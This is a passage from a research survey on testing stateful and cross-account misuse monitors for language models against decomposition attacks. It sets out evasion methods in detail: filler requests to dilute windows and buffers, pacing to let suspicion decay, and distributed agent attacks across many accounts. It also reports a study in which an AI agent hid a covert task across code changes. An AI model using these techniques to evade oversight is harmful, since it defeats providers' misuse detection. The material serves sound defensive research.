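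How much an early flag matters depends on what follows it. If it stops the agent, it may interrupt a user who has done nothing harmful. But for an account-level monitor that silently adds up evidence, a flag on a preparatory step could be useful. Of the 21 early flags the researchers examined, many fell on preparatory steps, and one came before any harmful content. The content monitor, however, often flagged the user's request immediately before the agent committed to it, which a provider might consider good timing. Allowing flags up to four messages before the window raised the scores of five monitors by 14 to 27 points.

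Refusals raise the same issue. Pramod and colleagues copied harmful transcripts up to a chosen point and then had the agent refuse. With most of the models tested, monitors that judge actions still flagged 28% to 48% of the copies in which the agent refused at its first harmful step. The researchers count these flags as false positives because the agent did no harm, but a provider looking for persistent misuse would probably still want to record that the user had made the request.

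The window's position is partly a matter of judgment. Claude Opus 5 chose point E for the decomposition attacks, and a model from another company chose exactly the same message in 27 of 40 transcripts. The 10% limit is generous. With a 2% limit, five of the six combinations of core monitor and attack type had no usable threshold with Gemma 4.

### What stays fixed

In the static tests above, attacks never adapt to the stateful monitor being tested. The rewording in FragBench and in Azarafrooz's set ended before the stateful monitors ran, and it used feedback from judges that saw only one fragment or one session. Each attack is also run only once, so these scores don't measure how much retries would help an attacker. Pramod and colleagues state that good results on their benchmark are not evidence of robustness to a deliberate adversary.

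A fixed test set also fixes how requests are linked, which can affect which monitor looks best. On DecomposedHarm's tasks, a monitor that follows the recent conversation works well. But when Sun, Li and colleagues ran a monitor of that kind on their anonymous stream, it blocked more than 10% of harmless requests, presumably because its window mixed requests from unrelated users.

| Test set | Attack wording | Attempts against the tested monitor | Account linkage | Share of harmful traffic | Difficulty of the harmless cases |
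|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSD, single-request test (Brown and colleagues) | One small model wrote all the decompositions | One | Not used | Varied by the testers; AUC does not depend on it | Fairly hard: questions on the same hazardous subjects |
| DecomposedHarm, agent tasks | One split per task, checked by people | One | Complete, within one conversation | Half of the tasks | Easy: ordinary tasks with several steps |
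| TwinGate (Sun, Li and colleagues) | Up to three splits per goal, kept only if they worked | One per split | None | About 1% of tasks | Easy: Llama Guard removed suspicious-looking requests |
| FragBench (Mehta and colleagues) | Reworded until a stateless judge allowed it | One | Through sessions and shared files or addresses | A minority of events, tiny for some campaigns | Uncertain: a model invented the logs |
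| Cross-session set (Azarafrooz) | Two versions, one reworded against a session-level judge | One | Complete, across all sessions in a case | 26 of 54 cases | Half ordinary, half attack-like |
| Unified benchmark, decomposition attacks (Pramod and colleagues) | DecomposedHarm's requests with new agent replies | One | Complete, within one conversation | Half of the main set | Easy, with refusals scored separately |

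## Experiments that run fixed and adaptive attackers against the same defence

Researchers have to run fixed and adaptive attackers against the same defence to find out how much a fixed test set overstates a monitor's performance. Most such comparisons so far involve stateless defences, such as jailbreak filters. The main exception is in image recognition, where researchers proposed stateful monitors in 2019.

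### Average failure and worst case

Suppose an attacker could word a request in 1,000 ways, and a monitor misses 10 of them. A fixed test that draws wordings at random will measure a miss rate of about 1%. An attacker who searches until they find one of the 10 can reuse it, and will succeed nearly every time until the provider changes the monitor. Both rates are correct, but the first is for a random wording and the second is for one the attacker has already seen work.

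Let s(a) be the chance that attack a succeeds. A fixed test with N attacks estimates

average failure = (s(a₁) + s(a₂) + … + s(a_N)) / N,

while an adaptive attacker looks for

worst case = the largest s(a) among all attacks the attacker budget allows.

Unlike the worst case, the average depends on which attacks the testers chose. But testers can only find a lower bound on the worst case, because their search may miss the best attack.

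### What repeated attempts add up to

Even an attacker who learns nothing gains from trying again. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p at 1%, 100 attempts succeed at least once about 63% of the time, and 300 attempts about 95% of the time.

When attempts are not independent, the formula can overestimate or underestimate the attacker's chance of success. If the monitor always gives the same verdict on the same request, and 1% of requests get through, then sending one request 100 times still works only 1% of the time. If the attacker learns from each failure, the chance of at least one success climbs much faster than the formula predicts. For example, if the chance of success starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point with each attempt, at least one of ten attempts succeeds 43% of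 the time, compared with 10% for ten independent attempts at 1%.

A monitor that remembers failed attempts pulls the other way. Let each failed attempt carry a probability b of getting the account banned. The chance that an account succeeds before its ban, however long the attacker keeps trying, is

p / (p + (1 − p)b).

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success (p) and each failure has a 10% chance of leading to a ban (b), the attacker has about a 9% chance of succeeding before the account is banned. An attacker who can open new accounts that the provider cannot link to the old ones will still succeed eventually. This takes 100 attempts on average, the same as without bans, but the attacker needs about 11 accounts. The monitor's memory can also harm legitimate users, who often rephrase a request after a mistaken block and so accumulate failed attempts.

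### Twelve defences under stronger attack

The largest set of matched comparisons comes from an October 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues, who attacked twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Three of the defences add instructions to the model's prompt, three train the model on examples of attacks, four are filters, and two rely on information that the attacker supposedly lacks. The defences' developers had mostly tested them on fixed collections of known attacks, or with general-purpose attack software run on a small computing budget and not adapted to the defence. Most had reported attack success rates near zero.

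For each defence, Nasr and colleagues chose the methods they thought most likely to work. They used gradient methods; reinforcement learning, which trains an attacking model on the results of its own attempts; and search methods, in which a language model rewrites the most promising attempts. More than 500 people also took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve defences.

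The following figures are for prompt injections against an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The fixed attack is a single well-known template, and the search could use up to 800 queries per task. The median covers only the tasks where the search succeeded.

| Defence | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive search succeeds | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting (marks trusted text) | 28% | 99% | 14 |
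| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| MELON (compares two runs of the agent) | 0% | 89% | 20 |

The fixed attack makes MELON look perfect and Model Armor look almost useless, but the adaptive search defeats both about equally often. PIGuard holds up best, but with it in place the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, down from 74%.

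When GPT-5 Mini ran the agent, the fixed attack never succeeded, even with no defence. A developer who relied on that test could have added any of these defences and reported an attack success rate of zero. The adaptive search succeeded on 75% of tasks without a defence and on 47% to 81% with one.

Human attackers did better than the automated search, which succeeded on 69% of the 29 combinations of defence and model that both groups attacked. At least one person succeeded on each of the 29. The best individual who tried them all succeeded on 75%, so the crowd's advantage came in large part from its size. Many people started afresh on each challenge, while the search had a single run.

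The competition also shows that a defence can fail in the worst case and still make attacks succeed less often. In one challenge, 11.1% of submissions succeeded against an undefended Gemini model and 0.4% succeeded when MELON was in place. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 250 of them at the lower rate for a 63% chance of success, compared with eight or nine at the higher rate. A stateful monitor would also have far more activity to detect in 250 attempts than in nine. The rates are rough, because they depend on who entered each challenge. In several challenges, submissions succeeded more often with a defence than without one.

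### What attackers learn from replies

In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) measured how much an attacker gains by seeing the defender's replies. In each of their 21 scenarios, one AI model tries to make another break a rule while doing a routine job. For example, the attacker may use forged review scores to get a rejected paper accepted, or try to extract a previous user's password. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles, in 945 contests of up to 15 rounds. In each round, the attacker could see its earlier attempts, the defender's replies and feedback from the scoring program.

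| Rounds allowed | Opus 4.6 defending | GPT-5.4 defending | Gemini 2.5 Pro defending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

An earlier abstract by Jain and colleagues gave slightly higher figures for 15 rounds, from 8.3% to 19.0%. Success was still rising when the contests ended, so the 15-round figures depend partly on when the researchers stopped.

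Extra attempts alone would explain some of the rise. Across the three defenders, attackers won 3 of the 945 contests in the first round, and 15 independent attempts at that rate would succeed about 4.7% of the time. The actual figure was 11.4%, though three successes are too few to estimate the first-round rate precisely. A control experiment on three scenarios separates learning from luck more clearly. With a limit of 15 attempts for both groups, attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests, while attackers without that history won none of 36.

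Opus was the attacker in 11 of the 13 wins, and GPT-5.4 in the other two. Feedback helps only an attacker that can use it, so a test with a weak attacker may find little difference between fixed and adaptive attacks and make the defence look stronger than it is. Using several attackers helps, since the three models together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone, although they ran three times as many contests.

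Jain and colleagues then reused their adaptive attacks as a fixed test, replaying the messages from 62 successful contests three times against each defender. The attacks worked again in 67% of trials against the model they had beaten, but in only 12% of trials against the other two. A developer who tests a new defence on attacks that broke an older one could therefore see a large improvement mostly because the attacks were not aimed at the new defence.

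### When the defender remembers

In the main contests, the defending model starts every round with no memory of earlier ones, as if the attacker had opened a new chat. Jain and colleagues also tested defenders that could read the previous rounds. When Opus attacked in three scenarios, this memory cut its wins from 31 of 54 contests (57%) to 17 of 54 (31%).

Nearly all of that improvement came from one task, extracting action items from a meeting transcript, where the attacker's wins fell from 13 of 18 to 1 of 18. Wins fell only from 13 to 11 on the password task and stayed at 5 on the forged reviews. Memory seems to help on tasks where the earlier attempts make the current one look suspicious.

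When the researchers gave the attacker instructions written for a defender with memory, its success rate fell further, from 31% to 15%. But an attacker can use whichever instructions work better, so 31% is the more appropriate estimate of the success rate against a defender with memory in these scenarios.

This kind of memory belongs to the model under attack and covers one conversation. A misuse monitor that adds up suspicion over an account or many accounts works differently, and there are reasons to think it could be either more or less effective.

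Even the quick successes in Nasr and colleagues' study typically took a dozen or more related attempts, which a stateful monitor could connect. In the search attacks on filters, the attacker also saw the filter's confidence score and verdict after every attempt, whereas a provider can flag an attempt without telling the attacker. Both points suggest that a 90% success rate against a stateless filter overstates what the same attacker would achieve against a good stateful monitor.

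Decomposition attacks, however, may need little searching. Jain and colleagues' attacker has to make a model break a rule, and most attempts fail visibly. Someone who splits a harmful task sends requests that the model is supposed to answer, so a monitor may have few failures to record. The experiments on stateless defences are good evidence that fixed tests can mislead by a wide margin, but measuring that margin for stateful monitors requires testing them directly.

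### Stateful monitors for image classifiers

Researchers have already run one round of such tests, with image classifiers. These can mislabel a picture after changes that a person would hardly notice. An attacker who can only send images and read the resulting labels finds those changes by trial and error, which usually takes thousands of nearly identical images.

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed detecting an attacker's search for an adversarial image. Their monitor keeps each account's past images and compares every new image with the 50 most similar ones. If the average distance is too small, the provider cancels the account. They set the threshold to flag 0.1% of ordinary images and acknowledge that a real service may need a lower false-positive rate.

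Two standard attacks still succeeded every time, but one triggered 288 detections on average and the other 6,377. Chen and colleagues measure the attacker's effort by the number of accounts needed, since each detection means opening a new one. They also tested adaptive attacks that disguised the images with simple changes, such as rotating them or changing their brightness. These attacks triggered fewer detections, but still at least a hundred on average.

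Later designs pooled images from all accounts, and their developers reported even better results. One, Blacklight, stopped every attack in its developers' tests, including disguised ones. Then Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, attacked four of these monitors, including the 2019 one, with a method that adapts to rejections. The attacker learns something from each rejection about how similar two images can be before the monitor reacts, and uses this to space out later images while still making progress. Success rates, which had been close to zero against the best defence, rose to almost 100% against all four.

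The developers of the broken monitors had tested them against adaptive attacks as well as fixed ones. Chen and colleagues designed adaptive attacks against their own defence, which withstood them, but a better attacker beat it four years later. A good result in an adaptive test is therefore evidence about the attackers the testers tried, and a provider should expect it to become less reliable as attackers improve.

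Chen and colleagues also disagree with Feng and colleagues about the cost of creating an account. The 2019 design assumes that each new account costs something because it requires, for example, a valid phone number or credit card. Feng and colleagues consider account creation so cheap that an attacker can trivially defeat per-account bans. The reseller network of 20,000 accounts that Anthropic found gives some support to Feng and colleagues' view, at least for well-funded attackers.

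A monitor could respond to spaced-out images by lowering the similarity at which it treats images as suspicious, but then it would flag more harmless users. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) studies this trade-off mathematically and derives upper limits on the detection rate for a general class of such monitors.

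Misuse of language models is harder to detect in one respect than the image attacks, which need many similar queries that a monitor can look for. A harmful task can be split into a few requests that have little in common, so a monitor has to identify their shared purpose.

### Hiding part of the monitor from the attacker

Feng and colleagues' attack learns from the live monitor. Other attackers can do much of their work in advance, and their success depends on how closely their practice target resembles the real one. In *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025), the attack succeeded 71% of the time when the attacker could query the real set of filters and see which part had blocked a request, and 33% of the time when the attacker prepared on a different set. The best non-adaptive attack had a 0% success rate. Knowing the defence's design also helps the attacker. On a Llama model,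 Nasr and colleagues' search beat MELON 76% of the time without information about how it worked and 95% of the time with full knowledge of its design.

Keeping a design secret is a fragile protection, because one leak ends it. The usual alternative in computer security is to publish the design and keep a random key secret, since the provider can replace a key. Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking*, apply this idea to monitors. They choose a random direction w in the space of the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while writing. They then train the model so that its activations h point towards w when a response breaks the provider's rules and away from it otherwise. The monitor computes

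similarity = (h · w) / (‖h‖ ‖w‖)

at several layers of the model, averages the result over the response, and raises a flag if the average exceeds a threshold. The direction w is the key. An attacker can build a practice monitor of the same design, but has to use a different key.

The researchers compared this monitor with two public filters and with an activation monitor without a key. The figures below are the share of harmful responses each monitor missed when it flagged 1% of harmless ones. All the attacks come from AutoDAN, a program that repeatedly rewrites prompts.

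| Monitor | Attack prepared without any monitor | Attack prepared on a practice monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 90% | 85% |
| Qwen3Guard | 88% | 79% |
| Activation monitor without a key | 75% | 93% |
| Activation monitor with a secret key | 68% | 37% |

Attackers gain a lot from practising against the activation monitor without a key, because anyone who trains a similar monitor gets roughly the same one. With the keyed monitor, attacks that evaded one key evaded another only 37% of the time on average (range 24% to 59%). Practising on four keys at once did not improve the odds against a fifth. Only 16 of 1,000 candidate attacks evaded all four practice monitors, and 6 of those evaded the new one. If the attacker's practice key matches the provider's, the key gives no protection, because every attack that evades the practice monitor also evades the real one.

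The 37% needs the same caution as the 15% in Jain and colleagues' memory experiment, because attacks prepared without any monitor evaded the keyed monitor 68% of the time. An attacker who knew these results would skip the practice. The two columns use different prompts, so the comparison is approximate. But if we take the worse figure in each row, the keyed monitor misses 68% of harmful responses and the others miss 88% to 93%. The key still helps, but much less than it appears to from the second column alone.

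Aremu and colleagues also assume that the attacker never sees the deployed monitor's decisions. That assumption holds if the monitor's flags are silent, but not if the provider blocks requests or bans accounts based on them.

The keyed monitor is stateless, but for a cross-account monitor, other users' traffic already acts as something like a key. That traffic isn't chosen at random, though, and an attacker may be able to guess enough about what ordinary users send to build a useful practice version of the monitor.

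## Experiments on cover traffic and pacing within one history

An attacker writes the whole history that an account-level monitor reads, whereas a cross-account monitor has the advantage of also using traffic that the attacker cannot see. But if the provider can link all of an attacker's requests, that history contains every piece of the harmful task. Sun and colleagues point out that the good results published for stateful monitors come from this setting, where the monitor sees the same history from which the attacker combines the answers. The attacker can still hide the harmful requests among harmless ones or spread them over time.

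### A rolling window and a ranked buffer

Brown and colleagues tested two account-level defences in their 2025 benchmark, BSD. The simpler one is a rolling window, in which a classifier reads the account's latest requests before each decision. The classifier's context limits the window's size, which they assumed to be 30 requests of about 1,000 tokens each. The window worked well when half of an attacker's requests were harmful, but it failed when the attacker added enough filler.

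Suppose the window holds four requests, and the treasure-hunt contestant asks three cooking questions after each of four treasure-hunt questions. The window then never contains more than one treasure-hunt question, so the monitor does no better than a stateless one, although the full history of 16 requests reveals the plan. An attacker with n harmful requests needs (n − 1)(k − 1) harmless ones to keep any two harmful requests out of the same window of k. For twelve harmful requests and a window of 30, that is 319 harmless requests, which software can easily write and send.

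The ranked buffer keeps requests according to how suspicious they look instead of how recent they are. It works as follows:

1. A version of Llama Guard 3, fine-tuned on decomposition attacks, scores each request for harmfulness.
2. The monitor keeps the account's 30 highest-scoring requests, or all of them if there are fewer than 30.
3. A classifier reads these requests together, from the most to the least suspicious, and labels the user harmful or harmless. The researchers tried both the fine-tuned Llama Guard and the much larger Llama 3 70B in this role.
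4. If the label is "harmful", the provider denies the user's later requests.

If the treasure-hunt questions score between 4 and 7 out of 10 and the cooking questions score 1 or 2, a four-place buffer keeps all four treasure-hunt questions, no matter how many cooking questions follow. Only a higher-scoring request can displace one of them.

Filler still causes two problems. First, some harmless requests score high by accident, and a longer history contains more of them. If one harmless request in 50 scores above 7, a contestant who sends 200 harmless requests will have four of these on average, enough to push out every treasure-hunt question. Second, harmless users have long histories too. The buffer holds everything from a user who has sent 30 requests, but only the most suspicious 7.5% from one who has sent 400. A harmless user's buffer therefore looks more suspicious the longer they remain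 a customer, and a diluted attacker's buffer looks more like a harmless user's. To catch the same share of attackers, the classifier has to flag more harmless users, which lowers its precision.

### How well the buffer worked

Brown and colleagues sampled harmless and harmful users with histories of 10 to 400 requests, and compared judging single requests with judging users by their buffers. Using buffers raised the AUC only from 0.76 to 0.79 for the fine-tuned Llama Guard, but from 0.71 to 0.86 for Llama 3 70B. The larger model gained more, presumably because it is better at working out what 30 requests have in common. Even with buffers, it ranked an attacker below a harmless user about one time in seven. Brown and colleagues also report that filler could still raise the false-positive rate significantly for every classifier they considered.

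Their appendix seems more encouraging. These are the precision figures when each monitor catches 90% of its harmful cases.

| Harmful share of requests | Precision, single requests | Precision, ranked buffer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 15.6% | 18.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.5% | 13.0% |
| 1 in 400 | 0.4% | 18.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 13.9% |
| 1 in 4,000 | 0.0% | 17.4% |

The buffer's precision is low, but it does not fall steadily as filler increases. The appendix also lists a "false-positive rate", but those values always equal one minus the precision, so they are the share of flags that are wrong (81% to 87% for the buffer). They don't measure how many harmless users the monitor flags.

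Much of the gap between the two columns comes from base rates. The single-request monitor flags individual requests, so its precision must fall as harmful requests become rarer. The buffer flags users, and adding filler does not make harmful users rarer.

The buffer's steady precision may also be misleading. If these histories were at most 400 requests long, as in the main experiment, fewer than 10% of the "harmful" users would have sent any harmful requests at a harmful share of 1 in 4,000. No monitor could tell the others from harmless users, so a precision of 17% would mostly reflect the proportion of harmful users in the sample, which the paper does not give. The AUC figures and the finding on false positives are better evidence of how the buffer handles dilution.

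The attacker in this test was also fairly weak. It added filler but did not try to lower the scores of its harmful requests, and the buffer relies on those requests scoring higher, on average, than harmless ones. FragBench found that ten rounds of rewording could get nearly all fragments past a stateless judge. If a reworded fragment scores no higher than an ordinary question, filler can easily keep it out of the buffer. A test that combined rewording with filler would be considerably harder for this defence.

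### Why another study found filler less harmful

Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues reached a much more optimistic conclusion in *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*, the study that introduced DecomposedHarm. Each time a new request arrives, their monitor rereads the conversation's requests, estimates the probability that the overall purpose is harmful, and halts the conversation if the estimate crosses a threshold. Decomposition attacks succeeded against GPT-4o 87% of the time on average, and the best version of the monitor had a defence success rate of 93%. Chen and colleagues report that their monitors stayed robust when attackers combined large numbers of random inserted tasks with automated red teaming, though according to Pramod and colleagues, the study also shows that inserted tasks make harmful goals harder to recognise.

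Pramod and colleagues used the same kind of attack in one part of their unified benchmark. Between every two consecutive harmful requests, they inserted a harmless request with a probability of one half.

| | BSD's ranked buffer | Sequential monitor | Unified benchmark with insertions |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the monitor reads | At most 30 of up to 400 requests | All requests so far | Varies; nearly all versions see every request so far |
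| Attacker | Adds filler, with no feedback | Adds random tasks and uses automated red teaming | Adds a fixed amount of filler, with no feedback |
| Harmless cases | Questions on hazardous subjects | Ordinary tasks | Ordinary tasks |
| Threshold | Many, summarised by AUC and precision–recall curves | One stopping threshold | At most 10% of harmless conversations flagged |
| Main measure | How well users are ranked | Share of attacks stopped in time | Share of attacks flagged |
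| Effect of filler | More false positives | Monitors "remain robust" | Share flagged falls by 1 to 5 percentage points |

The disagreement arises partly because the monitors read different inputs. Filler lengthens the sequential monitor's input but leaves the harmful requests in it. BSD's defences keep only some requests, and an attacker can influence which ones.

The harmful requests in DecomposedHarm also seem easier to recognise than those in BSD. In Pramod and colleagues' tests, judging the agent's messages one at a time gave an AUC of 0.90, whereas even a fine-tuned classifier reached only 0.76 on BSD's fragments. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first is based on the highest score in each conversation and the second on scores for individual prompts. But the gap is consistent with the choice of harmless cases in BSD, which are also questions about hazardous biology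 and computer security.

The metrics also differ. Defence success measures how many attacks the monitor stops, whereas Brown and colleagues were worried about the harmless users it flags. A monitor can keep stopping 93% of attacks under heavy filler while flagging more harmless conversations, in which case both studies would be right. A fair comparison would hold the false-positive rate per conversation or account fixed and increase the filler until the share of attacks caught began to fall.

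Pramod and colleagues' test is close to this but uses little filler. A typical attack has seven harmful requests and therefore six gaps, so they inserted about three harmless requests per conversation, or 30% of the total, compared with at least 90% in the appendix to BSD. With Gemma 4 as the monitor, the insertions changed no AUC by more than 0.012. With Qwen3.6, the share of attacks flagged fell by 2 to 5 percentage points. These results are good evidence that a monitor can detect attacks whose harmful requests are not adjacent, but weak evidence about how it would perform against an attacker who sends a hundred harmless requests for every harmful one.

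Longer inputs can defeat a monitor even when they fit in its context. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) reports an experiment that lengthened agent transcripts from 2 to 64 turns by surrounding the decisive detail with unrelated work. Two of the seven monitors tested were nearly perfect on short sessions and barely better than chance on long ones, and their short-session scores did not predict the failure. A provider that tests a sequential monitor on seven-request conversations therefore cannot assume the result will hold for conversations ten times as long.

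Showing a monitor more history does not always help. Pramod and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Hills and colleagues in which an AI agent spread a covert task across several proposed changes to a program. Monitors that just saw more of the history still failed, and only a monitor that tracked how suspicion built up from step to step caught the attack. The agent itself was the adversary in that study, so it could shape its actions to fit the cover, whereas a user who splits up a task has less control over what the agent does.

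### An attacker who responds to the monitor

Pramod and colleagues also ran a small exploratory test with an adaptive attacker. They took 40 harmful decomposition transcripts that a monitor had flagged and had Gemma 4 rewrite the agent's commentary. They allowed up to five attempts per transcript and, after each failure, gave Gemma feedback on where and why the monitor had raised a flag. A rewrite counted as a success only if it kept the harmful action.

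The attacker got 2 of the 40 transcripts past the monitor that judges the conversation's content. At the same threshold, it got none past the monitor that judges the agent's latest action. When the researchers reset that monitor's threshold to flag at most 10% of harmless conversations, 1 of 40 got through, which is compatible with a true rate as high as 13%. No attempt after the second round helped.

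This attacker could change only the agent's commentary, not the user's requests or the agent's actions, and it added no filler. In a real decomposition attack, the attacker writes the requests and usually controls the commentary only indirectly. Pramod and colleagues therefore present the result as evidence about a constrained attack on fixed transcripts. The result still suggests that the monitors weren't relying on a few incriminating phrases in the agent's commentary.

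### Letting suspicion expire

Few published experiments vary the time between requests or let a misuse monitor's memory expire. BSD's defences do not take time into account. The rolling window counts requests, so a contestant who asks one treasure-hunt question a month and nothing else gains no protection from the delay. The ranked buffer never drops a request because of its age.

A real provider may delete old records, and it may not want to hold a suspicious question against a customer for years. One solution is to let suspicion fade. Suppose each suspicious request adds one point to an account's score and the score halves after every period h, the half-life. If n such requests arrive at intervals of d, the score just after the last one is

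1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹, where r = 2^(−d/h).

In this example, the monitor flags an account when its score reaches 3 points, and the contestant asks the four treasure-hunt questions at different speeds. The last column shows the average score of a harmless user who asks a similar question every five days.

| Half-life | One question every six hours | One a day | One a week | Harmless user, average |
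|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3.1 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 7 days | 3.9 | 3.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 30 days | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.2 | 8.7 |

With a half-life of one day, the contestant avoids a flag by spreading the questions over three days instead of 18 hours. A half-life of 30 days catches even the three-week version, but it also gives the harmless user a far higher score than the contestant, so any threshold that spared the harmless user would also miss the attack.

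The closest experiment found something similar in ordinary computer security logs. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested a detector that accumulates risk for entities such as users and devices. Lengthening the half-life of that risk from 1 to 24 hours increased false positives from 9.7 to 120 a day. Recall within the top ten alerts fell from 0.56 to 0.33, so the ranking also got worse, which changing the alert threshold cannot fix. The study concludes that harmless noise accumulates faster than evidence of attacks, and recommends a separate long-term detector for slow attacks. The experiment varied the detector's memory, not the speed of the attacks. Because the figures come from security logs, they indicate a likely problem for misuse monitors but do not measure its size.

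Some defences can afford to forget because the attacker is short of time. *Mirage* (2026) analyses attacks in which someone tries to learn about other customers' prompts from how quickly a shared cache responds. Its defence gives suspicious patterns of requests a score S₀, which shrinks by a factor γ in each unit of time. The time the score takes to fall back to a threshold θ is

T = ln(θ/S₀) / ln γ.

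If the score is 12, the threshold is 3 and γ is one half per hour, this takes two hours. An attacker could wait that long between bursts of requests, but the provider's system keeps clearing old data from the cache. If it clears data at rate λ, the chance that the target data survive k probes at intervals of Δt is about e^(−λkΔt). With one clearance an hour on average, the data have less than a 0.01% chance of surviving 20 probes half an hour apart.

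A short memory is less of a problem for the provider when the misuse is urgent, as with propaganda before an election. Most decomposition attackers face no such deadline, since the answer to the question about the railway bridge will be just as useful next month.

A monitor with a window can also be slow to start. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) describes a conversation-level risk score with several components. One tracks whether the model's refusals are becoming less frequent, but it provides no useful information until its window has filled, and a short attack could be over by then. In the study's synthetic examples, another component rises with each additional fragment and does not have this delay, which is a reason to combine the two.

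### A simulated campaign

Lee (2026), in *Inference-Layer Security*, simulates the traffic of an imaginary AI provider, including campaigns that start quietly and respond to the provider's countermeasures. Simulation is attractive for studying pacing because researchers can rerun the same campaign at different speeds and know which accounts are malicious. But its results depend on settings that readers can easily mistake for findings.

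Lee assumes that the accounts in a distillation campaign send only harmless cover traffic for about the first ten days, then probe the model for three to ten days, and then enter an active phase with a median length of 33 days. Lee also assumes that the provider eventually identifies only 10% of distillation sessions, after a median delay of 90 days. Lee set the delays by hand to reflect the idea that quiet attacks take longer to resolve than conspicuous ones. In the simulation, a typical campaign therefore ends well before the provider would typically identify one of its sessions, but this follows from the settings and is not evidence about real providers.

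Lee trained a monitor on the simulated traffic, using features of each session and the account's totals and averages over the previous seven days. Its area under the precision–recall curve, where 1 is perfect, was 0.993 against the true labels but only 0.313 against the incomplete and sometimes wrong labels that a provider would have. At a false-positive rate of 1% of sessions, the monitor appeared to catch 99% of malicious sessions by the true labels and 38% by the provider's. When it flagged an attacker whom the provider had never identified, the flag counted as an error under the provider's labels. Missing labels made this monitor look much worse than it was, whereas a test set made up only of known campaigns can make a monitor look too good.

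Lee treats the near-perfect score as an optimistic ceiling, partly because the simulation builds in many of the patterns that the monitor then learns to detect. The most influential feature was the account's average number of requests over the previous seven days, which an attacker could reduce by slowing down. The next was how much of the subject range the account had covered in total, which a pause would not reset. Lee uses only a seven-day window and does not compare campaigns at different speeds, so the study doesn't show how much pacing would help.

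Researchers could use the simulator to find out by running campaigns with the same total number of requests over one, three and twelve months, against monitors with windows of 7, 30 and 90 days. They would need to hold the false-positive rate per account constant and report the share of campaigns caught and the number of days that pacing added. A campaign that avoids detection by taking a year may not be worth running if the attacker wants to copy a model that its maker will replace in six months.

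## A two-month red-team exercise against a cross-account monitor

An attacker who spreads a task over many accounts leaves little evidence in any one account's history. Brown and colleagues designed their May 2026 cross-account monitor for such attacks. It adds up evidence over clusters of similar requests, so the provider does not need to know which accounts belong to the same actor. The researchers tested the monitor on simulated traffic, and six people spent two months trying to get past it.

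### An attack that uses many accounts

Brown and colleagues built what they call a distributed agent attack. A supervising model receives the full goal and assigns narrow jobs to worker agents, each of which starts a fresh conversation in a separate account. The supervisor describes the jobs as ordinary engineering work and combines the results. The tasks are security exercises from the Cybench collection, in which the player must find a hidden string, for example by reverse-engineering an unfamiliar program.

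The supervisor was gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download. It solved none of ten hard tasks alone. With ten GPT-5.2 workers, it solved 37% when it disguised the purpose of the jobs and 40% when it did not, so the disguise lowered its success rate only slightly. Adding workers did not always help, since a version with twenty solved only 20%.

How much the attacker gains from disguised workers depends on the model they already have. GLM-5, a stronger downloadable model, solved 90% of the same ten tasks both alone and with disguised workers, so blocking those workers would have prevented almost nothing. Attackers are taking an interest in such models. The security company Bitsight tracked 16 underground forums from February to August 2026 and found that mentions of open-weight models such as GLM rose sharply, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for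 hackers' autonomous scans* (2026).

Brown and colleagues compared the distributed attack with one that split the task within a single conversation. At modest false-positive rates, a standard monitor, which reads one conversation at a time, caught nearly all the single-conversation attacks but only 20% of the distributed ones. It typically caught the single-conversation attack while the agent was still gaining access to the target, whereas the distributed attack could complete essentially the whole exploit before the monitor caught it.

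### How suspicion builds up in a cluster

The cross-account monitor handles each request as follows:

1. The standard monitor reads the request and the conversation so far, and gives them a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. The monitor computes the text's embedding, e, and looks for the cluster whose centre, c, gives the largest product e · c. If that product is below a set threshold, the request starts a new cluster. Otherwise it joins the existing one and shifts its centre slightly.
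3. The cluster stores the text with its score, discards duplicates and sorts the entries by suspicion.
4. The monitor decides whether to call a second language model, the judge. It does so if the request looks suspicious but not suspicious enough to refuse outright, or if the cluster has built up enough evidence.
5. The judge reads the most suspicious entries side by side, each labelled with its session, and allows or refuses the current request.

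A cluster has enough evidence when at least k earlier entries exceed a minimum score and the k highest scores satisfy

s₁ + s₂ + … + s_k > θ.

Suppose k is 4, θ is 1.5 and the minimum score is 0.3, while the standard monitor refuses a request outright only at 0.8. Four workers examine the same file from different accounts, and their requests score 0.35, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.45. Each score is well below 0.8, but their sum of 1.6 exceeds θ, so the judge reviews the next request in the cluster.

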